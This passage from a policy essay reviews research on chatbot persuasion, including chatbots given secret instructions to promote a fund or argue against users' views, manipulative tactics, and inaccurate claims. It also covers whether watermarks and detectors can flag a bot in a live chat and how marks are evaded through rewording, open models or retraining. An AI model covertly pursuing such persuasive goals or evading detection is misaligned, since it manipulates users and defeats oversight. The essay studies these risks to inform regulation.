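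It is harder to tell how much the adaptation itself contributes. GPT-4.5's written message had an effect of 6.9 points, about two-thirds of the same model's effect in conversation. The remaining third is a rough upper limit on what adaptation contributed, because a nine-minute conversation also has room for more facts than a 200-word message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample. In the most direct test, conducted in Poland, Lin and colleagues instructed one version of their chatbot not to adjust its tone or content to people's reactions. Its effect on vote choice did not differ detectably from the adaptive version's, but they divided their Polish participants among four versions and could have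 missed a sizeable difference.

Premise 3 therefore holds better for selecting facts than for adapting to the user. Ruth's chatbot probably owed more of its persuasiveness to its ready supply of favourable facts about Harbour than to learning that she had lost sleep in 2020.

Evaluators rated 81% of the claims in the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. In those conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

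The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. This supports regulating a chatbot's purpose, because it suggests that a one-sided selection of true statements can produce most of the persuasive effect.

(The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025. The results are a better guide to what makes a chatbot persuasive than to how persuasive today's chatbots are.)

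### The election experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the same kind of influence on choices between real candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The tests for the 2025 elections had about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American.

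| Election | Increase in people saying they would vote for the chatbot's candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These figures compare people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, so each combines two opposite effects. The change from before to after the conversation was smaller, for instance 5.0 points for Mark Carney. The figures also measure what people said they would do rather than actual votes.

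In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, an independent commentary on both sets of experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the American effect at 2–3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. That is more than political advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

Facts made the chatbots more persuasive here too, at least for one candidate. In Canada, support for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with a chatbot that could use facts, but by only 2.5 when its instructions ruled them out. The researchers found no such difference for Carney. In all three countries, the chatbots that backed right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stay truthful.

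Telling users a chatbot's purpose may not be enough to protect them. Nature Asia reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it persuaded them anyway. The warning didn't remove the effect, though it may have weakened it, which nobody can tell without an unwarned group. This favours limiting what operators may instruct a chatbot to do over only requiring them to disclose the instructions.

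*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Ruth's case, which involves a pension rather than a vote. The Google DeepMind study recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for tasks on politics, health and finance. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. Some then read cards that favoured one fund, while others talked to a chatbot with a secret goal of promoting one. One version of the chatbot was told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. Another was given the same goal but told only not to deceive.

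Both chatbots reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and got more people to stake a small bonus on their choice. The chatbot with manipulative orders did not do significantly better on these two measures than the one without, though it was better at strengthening preferences people already held. In the political conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies with those orders and 8.8% without, but across the experiments the frequency of cues did not consistently predict success. So a company could forbid its chatbot every listed manipulative tactic, give it a secret goal, and still influence what people do with their money. But the results varied by subject. On health supplements, the chatbot that had only a goal strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did.

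### What the rules would cover

Rosenberg wants regulators, at a minimum, to ban AI systems from using people's real-time reactions to persuade them. This looks like the wrong thing to ban. Read literally, the ban would stop a chatbot from answering Ruth's question about charges if the answer might win her over, but would let it recite ten favourable facts about Harbour to everyone. The experiments suggest that reciting the facts would still have much of the persuasive effect.

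El-Sayed and colleagues propose matching safeguards to the mechanisms of persuasion. They rank deception and manipulative strategies as the most harmful to a person's reasoning and personalisation as the least, because fitting a sound argument to someone's interests does not in itself impair their judgement. Developers can test for a mechanism by trying to get the model to use it. They can also train classifiers, programs that recognise the mechanism in a reply, to block such replies or penalise them during training. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and setting groups against each other.

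These safeguards work on the text, so nobody has to establish what the operator wanted. They are well suited to catching fearmongering, which is visible in a single reply. Cherry-picking is much harder to catch this way, since a reader can't tell from the chatbot's sentence about 2020 that Harbour did badly afterwards. Human feedback has a related weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice that a reply is manipulating them, and may even rate it highly.

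EU law already restricts some manipulation directly, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act applies only where a practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It is unclear whether a loss of £7,800 over 20 years would qualify, although the same loss across thousands of savers would be large. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr look instead to the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't currently govern chatbots. These rules require advertisements to be labelled as such, to name their sponsor, and to explain the main logic behind any targeting that uses personal data.

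### Whether anyone can define and check a purpose

A chatbot's purpose is harder to determine than its origin. The question of whether an AI wrote a reply usually has a yes-or-no answer. But if a company's system prompt instructs the chatbot to help savers and mention Harbour where suitable, it isn't obvious whether the chatbot has a persuasive purpose that the company must disclose. And a service that helps people stop smoking certainly has a persuasive purpose, but its users want it to have one.

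Checking a chatbot's purpose is also difficult. A company could publish a harmless description and run the chatbot on different instructions. Or the instructions could be harmless because the company had trained the goal into the model. The pension company might train its model on conversations that ended in a sale, then give it a prompt that asks only for helpful answers. Hackenburg and colleagues showed how effective this kind of optimisation can be. When software chose the most persuasive replies from a small open model that can run on a laptop, the model became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai therefore want transparency about what developers train models to achieve.

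Rauchfleisch and Jungherr concede that an intent disclosure can mislead because it depends on what the deployer reports. They propose making such disclosures binding and auditable, so that someone can compare the notice with the system and a false notice has consequences. This is a reasonable response to a company that lies about its prompt, because an inspector can read the prompt. It helps less with the problem of definition. The notice in their experiment quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and companies that expect to publish their instructions will write blander ones.

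Narrower rules might avoid some of this. A regulator could forbid instructions to recommend a product regardless of whether it suits the customer, and inspectors could look for such instructions without deciding the chatbot's overall purpose. To find a preference that came from training, inspectors would have to pose as many different savers, ask the chatbot the same questions each time, and see how often it recommended Harbour to people who would be better off staying where they were.

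## The case that chatbot persuasion is a small danger in ordinary use

Sceptics doubt that chatbots change enough minds in ordinary use to justify the time and money it takes to pose as hundreds of savers to catch one hidden preference. Most accept that chatbots can persuade, even better than champion debaters, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But researchers paid the people in such experiments to discuss a subject the researchers had picked. In ordinary life, a user has to start the conversation, stay in it, and let it reach the subject on which somebody wants to influence them.

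People seem to rarely ask chatbots for advice on how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

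In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, and only then can they accept or reject it. The usual chatbot experiment guarantees the first step and measures the second. Across everyone who uses a chatbot, both matter:

average effect = share of users who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one user in 50 ever has it, the average user moves by 0.2 points.

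In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) examined what chatbot persuasion means for political campaigns, using two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total. In one, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In the other experiment, on three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

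Chen and colleagues then tried to get people to talk to the chatbot without forcing them. They spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations in which the user typed something. They also tried offering a dollar per conversation, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in studies.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
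|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect, so $3.68 ÷ 0.05 gives about $74.

In Chen and colleagues' estimate, the chatbot looks cheaper than the YouTube advertisement only because of a lopsided assumption, which they acknowledge. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost more.

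Reaching many people was also hard. The advertisement offering a dollar reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, fewer than 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were not a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but warned that this could change as more people used them.

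That calculation applies to a campaign that has to buy its audience. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, and could try to persuade it by changing the chatbot's instructions.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Something like this happened in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began clumsily bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A subtler attempt might escape notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such an attempt would work.

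The researchers built a full chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, running on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and encouraged those who already used AI to bring over their preferences from their usual chatbot. For four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing small paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

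The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

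The hidden instruction told the chatbot to wait until the conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences making its case, at most once per conversation. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any topic.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about money and work. Both features made it a good topic for hidden persuasion, if such persuasion works anywhere in politics.

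| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation was about ten times as effective as eight weeks of hidden hints. The effect of the hints is also hard to distinguish from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 for the attitude measure, and from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points for the monthly payment.

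### Why exposure was the bottleneck

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-argument group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page, for all three groups. By the end, still only 60% of the hidden-argument group had encountered it, and the chatbot had raised it in about 3.4% of their conversations. The chatbot would have had fewer chances to bring up most other political subjects. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the service and abortion in 0.04%.

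However, low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-argument group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the argument reached, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap, and the weaker effect on people who did hear the argument accounts for the remaining factor of five.

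The hints' weakness isn't surprising, since the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. More frequent hints didn't seem to help either. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings heard the chatbot's case more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded. The chatbot was still limited by attention, because it lacked a user willing to spend several minutes on the subject.

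The tenfold figure probably exaggerates the difference, though, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a hint might have been weeks old when they measured its effect. They also cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the effect fell from 13 points to 5 in five weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly, it would drop to about 0.14, or four times that of the hints.

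The most difficult result for the sceptics comes from a side experiment in the third week of the settling-in period. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations three weeks later and no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

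Velez and colleagues ran this test partly to check that their service could persuade anyone, and it could. The instruction here was as secret as the one about basic income, but its effect was about five times as large. The subjects and questions differed, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that secrecy was not why the main effect was small. A hidden instruction can work reasonably well when the user has come to talk about the subject.

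Sceptics also expect users to punish a company that tries this. People in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, each by about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. But they trusted it about as much as the other groups did and did not send detectably fewer messages, so a company might accept these effects.

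### The missing effects in the real world

If chatbots were changing minds on a large scale, some sign of it should have appeared by now. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon thinks getting people's attention is hard and shifting a view they already hold is harder.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion and found almost none. One campaign in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges.

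Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But these advertisements were not conversations, and Republicans might have done even worse without them. An effect of about a point would also be impossible to detect within a four-point polling error that has many possible causes.

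The evidence from foreign propaganda has a similar problem, because OpenAI could report only the operations it caught, and more successful ones may have escaped detection. In its first report on covert operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

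In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the absence of observed real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI's overall ability to persuade lies between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. The main counterexample is the Zurich experiment on Reddit, where AI-written comments changed the minds of people who had not signed up for a study. It is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it first appears, because users of that forum post their opinions so that others will argue with them, whereas a campaign has to buy people's attention.

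### Voters who ask for advice

Some people ask chatbots to help them decide how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. He explained his political principles, and when he brought up immigration, ChatGPT gave a longer answer than he wanted. No researcher paid him to have the conversation, and it was far longer than those in most experiments.

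Conversations about elections also become more common as a vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share of American Claude conversations about elections or voting at more than 5% on Election Day, about ten times the September figure. Most people wanted information rather than help choosing how to vote, but they were much more likely to ask for that help in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests.

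This weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Velez and colleagues suggest that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade. That may be true of a Senate race, but it is less convincing for a judicial race, where even an engaged voter may know nothing about either candidate.

A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. If 0.51% of all conversations concerned elections and these were spread evenly among users, someone who had 100 conversations over ten weeks would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.9949¹⁰⁰) of having at least one about elections. In reality, such conversations cluster among people interested in politics, so the share of users who have one is lower, but it could still be far above 0.51%.

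The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), researchers testing seven chatbots found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Four of the five chatbots that NPR's own reporters tried gave them lists of candidates to vote for. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

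This shows that some people are willing to consult chatbots about politics, though not that anyone had instructed the chatbots to favour a candidate. In a June 2026 poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters open to using AI for political information said they would use it for fact-checking. These voters may be less guarded than people who know to expect an argument.

Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR about a different worry, that a chatbot may select information that reinforces what the user already thinks. The experiment on basic income could not have detected this because its chatbot always argued against the user's view.

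Using a chatbot should be compared with what voters would otherwise do. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their options in a county clerk's office. A somewhat unreliable chatbot may be better than guessing. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying chatbots' political answers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

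### How far the field experiment applies

The field experiment tested one issue, with one set of instructions, on people who knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. Persuasion was probably easier than usual because participants had few settled views on the issue, and the payments and suggested questions gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them. The effect would probably be smaller in a heated election.

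Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers told the chatbot to be brief and subtle, and they changed only its instructions. A company could also train the model to persuade, which Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments found effective. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust compared with the years someone might spend with the same assistant.

The result applies least well to conversations where the user raises the subject. Ruth opened the pension company's chatbot to ask about moving her pension, so nearly all of its users receive the company's message. The chatbot can discuss pensions from the start and keep discussing them without arousing suspicion. Her situation is closer to the social media test than to the test on basic income. The finance task in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment also supports this exception, because a secret goal changed how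 people divided their money.

Scams also differ because they can succeed with few replies. A reply rate of 1.7% is far too low for a campaign that needs a majority, but a fraudster can profit from it. Suppose a fraudster's chatbot texts a million people, 1.7% reply, and one in 100 of those loses £2,000. (The last two figures are invented, and the reply rate for a scam is assumed to be the same.) The fraudster takes £340,000 from 170 victims, even though the average effect on the million people is almost zero.

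Users of AI companions come back every day and talk about personal matters, so there is plenty of attention to exploit. The evidence on political persuasion does not show how much influence a companion could gain over months.

A small average effect can still matter in politics when one company serves a large part of the electorate. Suppose four million people vote in a referendum, half of them use the same chatbot, and half of those users start out opposed to the proposal. If hidden instructions convert 1% of these one million opponents, 10,000 votes change sides and the margin moves by 20,000, or half a percentage point. That would reverse a result of 50.2% to 49.8%. The 1% is Velez and colleagues' central estimate, and the true effect could be zero, but they also warn that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

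### What follows for policy

If the sceptics are right, open persuasion deserves most of the attention. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a meaningful effect would have to raise political subjects more often or argue harder, and either would make the attempt easier to detect. Outside auditors could regularly ask popular chatbots the same questions and look for answers that suddenly become more political, without needing access to anyone's private conversations.

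Burdensome safeguards on every conversation become harder to defend. At the September rate, a rule covering all conversations to protect those about elections would affect about 195 others for each election conversation. On Election Day, it would affect fewer than 20. This hardly matters for a short notice, which inconveniences people so little, but storing every transcript or capping the length of every conversation would burden people who only wanted help with a recipe. The sceptics' evidence therefore supports stricter rules for particular subjects and periods, such as ballot advice in the weeks before a vote.

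But the social media test suggests that regulators should look for hidden persuasion as well as open persuasion. Its chatbot hid its goal and still changed attitudes, because people had come to discuss the subject it had instructions about. People do the same in nearly every conversation with a financial advice or sales chatbot, so the small effect on views about basic income is a poor reason to exempt these chatbots.

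## Can a live conversation be marked or detected in time to help?

Ruth would learn nothing new from software that recognised AI text, but it could help someone chatting with a bot that poses as a fellow saver, if the warning came before they transferred the money. How soon it could come depends first on how many words the software needs, which is fairly simple to calculate for text watermarks.

### How the evidence builds up

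Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme with green and red lists, which is the easiest to analyse. The green tokens are the ones the software favours. In the version with a secret key, each new token takes four steps:

1. The language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, based on the text so far.
2. The watermarking software feeds the previous token and the key into a random number generator that always gives the same output for the same input.
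3. The software uses that output to pick a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the favoured tokens.
4. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every favoured token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token.

Setting δ to 2 multiplies a favoured token's odds against an unfavoured one by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is favoured, the favoured word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack", it will almost always write "Obama", whichever list the word is on. The pattern therefore builds up only where more than one word is plausible.

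To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the list for each position and counts the favoured tokens. This doesn't require the language model. The test statistic is

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, s is the number of them that are favoured, and γ is the favoured fraction of the vocabulary. A writer who knew nothing of the lists would land on about γT favoured tokens by luck, so the top of the fraction is the excess over luck. The bottom is the standard deviation of the count, or how much luck typically varies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which about 3 human texts in 100,000 would pass by chance.

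### A chat in 70-token replies

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that 65% of the tokens in a bot's replies are favoured. Then s is 0.65T, and

z = (0.65T − 0.5T) / √(0.25T) = 0.3√T

A 70-token reply (about 50 words) has an expected z of about 2.5. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would not help much, because a service that scanned a million human messages a day would then get about 6,000 false alarms instead of about 30.

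The expected z reaches 4 at about 178 tokens, but half of marked texts of that length would still score below 4. Catching 95% of marked texts takes about 345 tokens, or five replies. Pooling six replies gives a z of about 6.1, which is very strong evidence, but if the bot needed only six replies to persuade someone, the detection would come after the conversation had ended.

A checker's running total would typically pass 4 at the third reply. That might be soon enough for a saver who takes a week to consider a pension transfer, but not for someone the bot asks for a bank password in its second message.

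The 65% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues set δ to 2 and had a small model write news-style text, about 80% of the tokens were favoured, and the checker detected 98.4% of the 200-token samples.

| Share of tokens that are favoured | Expected z for a 70-token reply | Tokens needed for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.5 | 178 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 45 |
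| 100% | 8.4 | 16 |

(The last row requires software that bans unfavoured tokens outright, which spoils the prose wherever only one word will do.)

So a single chat message may sometimes carry a readable watermark. But a conversation about pensions would probably carry a weaker one than the news-style text did, because it would be full of fund names, dates and charges. Claude's watermark uses a different method with undisclosed settings, so outsiders can't work out the equivalent figures for it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a very short passage may not contain enough text for a reliable signal.

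A checker that pools replies should leave out the user's own messages. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) lists mixing with other text among the things that can hide the mark. If someone pastes in the whole conversation, including 420 tokens of their own, the expected z drops from 6.1 to about 4.3. The checker should also count each repeated pair of tokens only once, since a pair that happens to be favoured would otherwise add to the score every time. Repeated phrases such as "I understand your concern" therefore provide less evidence than their word count suggests.

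A single long reply can be enough to detect the watermark. If Ruth asks her chatbot to explain pension transfers and gets a 400-token answer, its expected z is 6.0, which passes the threshold. But Ruth already knows she is talking to a chatbot. A bot that poses as a human has good reason to write short messages, as people do in chats, and the watermark is hardest to detect in those.

Those short messages may not carry a mark. The EU's Code of Practice exempts passages of up to 200 tokens, about the length at which the mark in this example becomes readable. *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), an early version of the Code, raised the concern that marking very short texts would make them worse. If each reply counts as a separate text, a bot could talk to someone for weeks in 70-token messages without its provider having to mark any of them. Anthropic goes further than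 the Code and watermarks all text from the models that support it.

### Who could run the check

Thousands of people may see a fake picture, and a single suspicious fact-checker among them can test it. In a private conversation with a bot posing as a person, the only human present is the one it has fooled, who would have to become suspicious and then find a way to check.

Few people could get access to a checker. Anthropic's text checker is in a private preview for organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers and schools, along with some businesses that need to check their own output. OpenAI describes its public checker as a tool for images and audio files. Stellman (2026) also complains about the lack of access to text checking in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. The European Commission expects providers to make the means of detection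 available to anyone who may be exposed to the content. Limiting access to a list of eligible organisations is hard to reconcile with that, although the Code permits such a list for plain text.

Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, give two decent reasons for the restriction. Anyone with an unrestricted checker could edit a text repeatedly until the mark disappeared. They could also scan a stranger's posts to learn which subjects that person relies on AI for, and use this to target them. Huang and colleagues built a prototype in which each key works only on certain kinds of output, such as text on one topic. A bank's app could then hold a key that works only on financial text. But the method assumes that the model has plenty of choice in its wording, so it doesn't solve the problem with short replies.

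The Commission wants checkers to eventually run on people's own devices. This would remove much of the privacy problem, because a messaging app could keep a running total for each contact without sending the conversation to anyone. But fraudsters would have the same app and could use software to reword each message until it passed, so the checker would probably catch only careless ones.

Someone without the key might try to detect a watermark by questioning the bot. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks. The test repeatedly has the model write out a number and then choose one of four words, such as names of fruits. Because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the digits should shift the choice of word consistently. The first ten versions of the test found no watermark.

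A redesigned version, with nearly 5,000 usable answers, did find a shift in Fable that was absent from two sibling models without a stated watermark. Desyatirikov still called the planned test inconclusive, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others. After Anthropic began marking the siblings, one of them showed a shift of the same size with no refusals, so the watermark is probably the explanation. But the experiment tested only whether a known model had a watermark at all, and it took thousands of answers, so nobody could do the same with an unknown bot in the middle of a chat.

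### How a conversation loses its mark

A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives when someone reads a reply aloud or retypes it exactly. Suppose a victim records a call and transcription software gets 5% of the tokens wrong at random. Each match in the simple scheme depends on two tokens, so about 90% of the excess matches survive (0.95²), and the z-score for six replies falls only from 6.1 to about 5.5.

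In practice, the check still fails in most cases when the words are spoken or retyped. Few people record their calls, and a listener can't count favoured words by ear. A scammer who types out an AI's suggestions will also tend to reword them, which removes more of the favoured words than a few transcription errors would.

The person who runs the bot can avoid the watermark even more easily by using an open model without the watermarking software. Developers can train some watermarks into the model itself, so it needs no extra software. But Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, notes that individuals can retrain an open model to change its behavior, and a trained-in watermark might not survive this.

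A company could lose the watermark by accident. On six older Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if the company changes the settings that control how the model samples words.

If a mark survives editing, someone can change a few words of a marked text and make the provider appear responsible for the altered version. Puccetti calls this spoofing. If Ruth later complained that the chatbot had quoted her a charge of 0.1 percentage points, a watermark in her copy of the message would not show whether the chatbot or Ruth had written that figure.

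A mark also would not show who was behind a hidden bot. According to Anthropic, its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat. The Commission treats this as a requirement of data protection law and wants marks to show how content was made without processing information about who made it.

### Detectors and short messages

Since detectors don't need a mark, they look like the obvious tool for catching a bot whose operator has left it out. But a short message gives them very little to work with. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, uses a standard formula for the lowest error rate that any detector could achieve when half the texts are human and half are AI:

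lowest error rate = ½ × (1 − D)

D measures how much the AI's writing differs from human writing. It is 0 if humans and the AI are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same one. If D is 0.2, the best possible detector is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a message like "I moved mine last year, best thing I ever did", D is probably small, because plenty of people would write exactly that. Small differences in style add up over a long conversation, so D rises.

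Ganie draws a much stronger conclusion, that detection will become impossible as AI writing converges on human writing. This depends on the convergence happening, which the formula can't establish. Anthropic notes that AI models still have noticeable habits, such as overusing the word "quietly". The argument is also weaker against watermarks, because marked text looks quite unlike human text to someone who holds the key.

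The accuracy figures Ganie collects come from much easier conditions than a chat. One detector reached 98% accuracy in distinguishing GPT-4's summaries from human-written Wikipedia entries. Other research found that paraphrasing could reduce detectors' accuracy almost to chance. GPT-4 is now an old model, and an encyclopedia entry is many times longer than a chat message, so we can infer very little from the 98% about whether a detector could spot a bot in a pensions forum.

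### Where live checking does help

Detectors are more promising for voice calls, because a few seconds of speech contain far more data than a text message, and a cloned voice may leave traces in the sound whatever the words are. But few calls use cloned voices. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real voices, and that one call in 10,000 uses a clone. In a million calls, it would catch 90 clones and flag about 10,000 real people. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right, and people would soon ignore the alarms.

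The same detector would be far more useful if a company ran it only on calls in which someone asks for an urgent, confidential payment. If one in 20 of those calls used a clone, then in 1,000 calls it would catch 45 clones and wrongly flag 9 or 10 genuine callers, so more than four in five alarms would be correct. A false alarm would also take little time to check, because the employee can hang up and call back on a known number. The Ferrari executive got the same protection by asking about a book, but a detector wouldn't have depended on the executive thinking to ask.

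Text checks work better on an account than on a single conversation, because a forum's moderators can check everything the account has posted. If a bot's model carries the mark from the earlier example and the moderators have access to the checker, 20 comments of 70 tokens each give an expected z of about 11. The first few people who argue with the bot get no protection, but the moderators can warn the rest. Most people who read the Zurich researchers' comments on Reddit could have benefited from such a check. Romance scams also last long enough for this check, since 50 messages of 20 tokens each would give an expected z of 9.5.

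Susser and colleagues would go further and stop judging individual texts. They compare watermarking to wastewater testing, which shows how widely a disease has spread in a town without diagnosing anyone. If one comment in ten on a forum carried the example's mark, a sample of 10,000 comments would have a z-score of about 25, even though the mark could not be detected in most of the marked comments individually. The moderators would know they had a problem, but not which accounts were causing it. A private chat offers no such pool of text unless the company running the service examines its users' messages.

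The Commission also mentions having AI agents prove who they are. An agent could present a signed electronic attestation of its identity and what it has authority to do, held in an EU digital identity wallet. This would work from the first message, however short, because the signature is attached to the speaker rather than the words. It would help people recognise a bank's real agent, but it would expose a fraudulent one only if people had learned to expect an attestation and distrust any agent without one. It would also not flag the pension company's chatbot, which could present a valid attestation.

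### What the EU guidelines concede

Points 38 and 88 of the Commission's guidelines deal most directly with marks in live exchanges.

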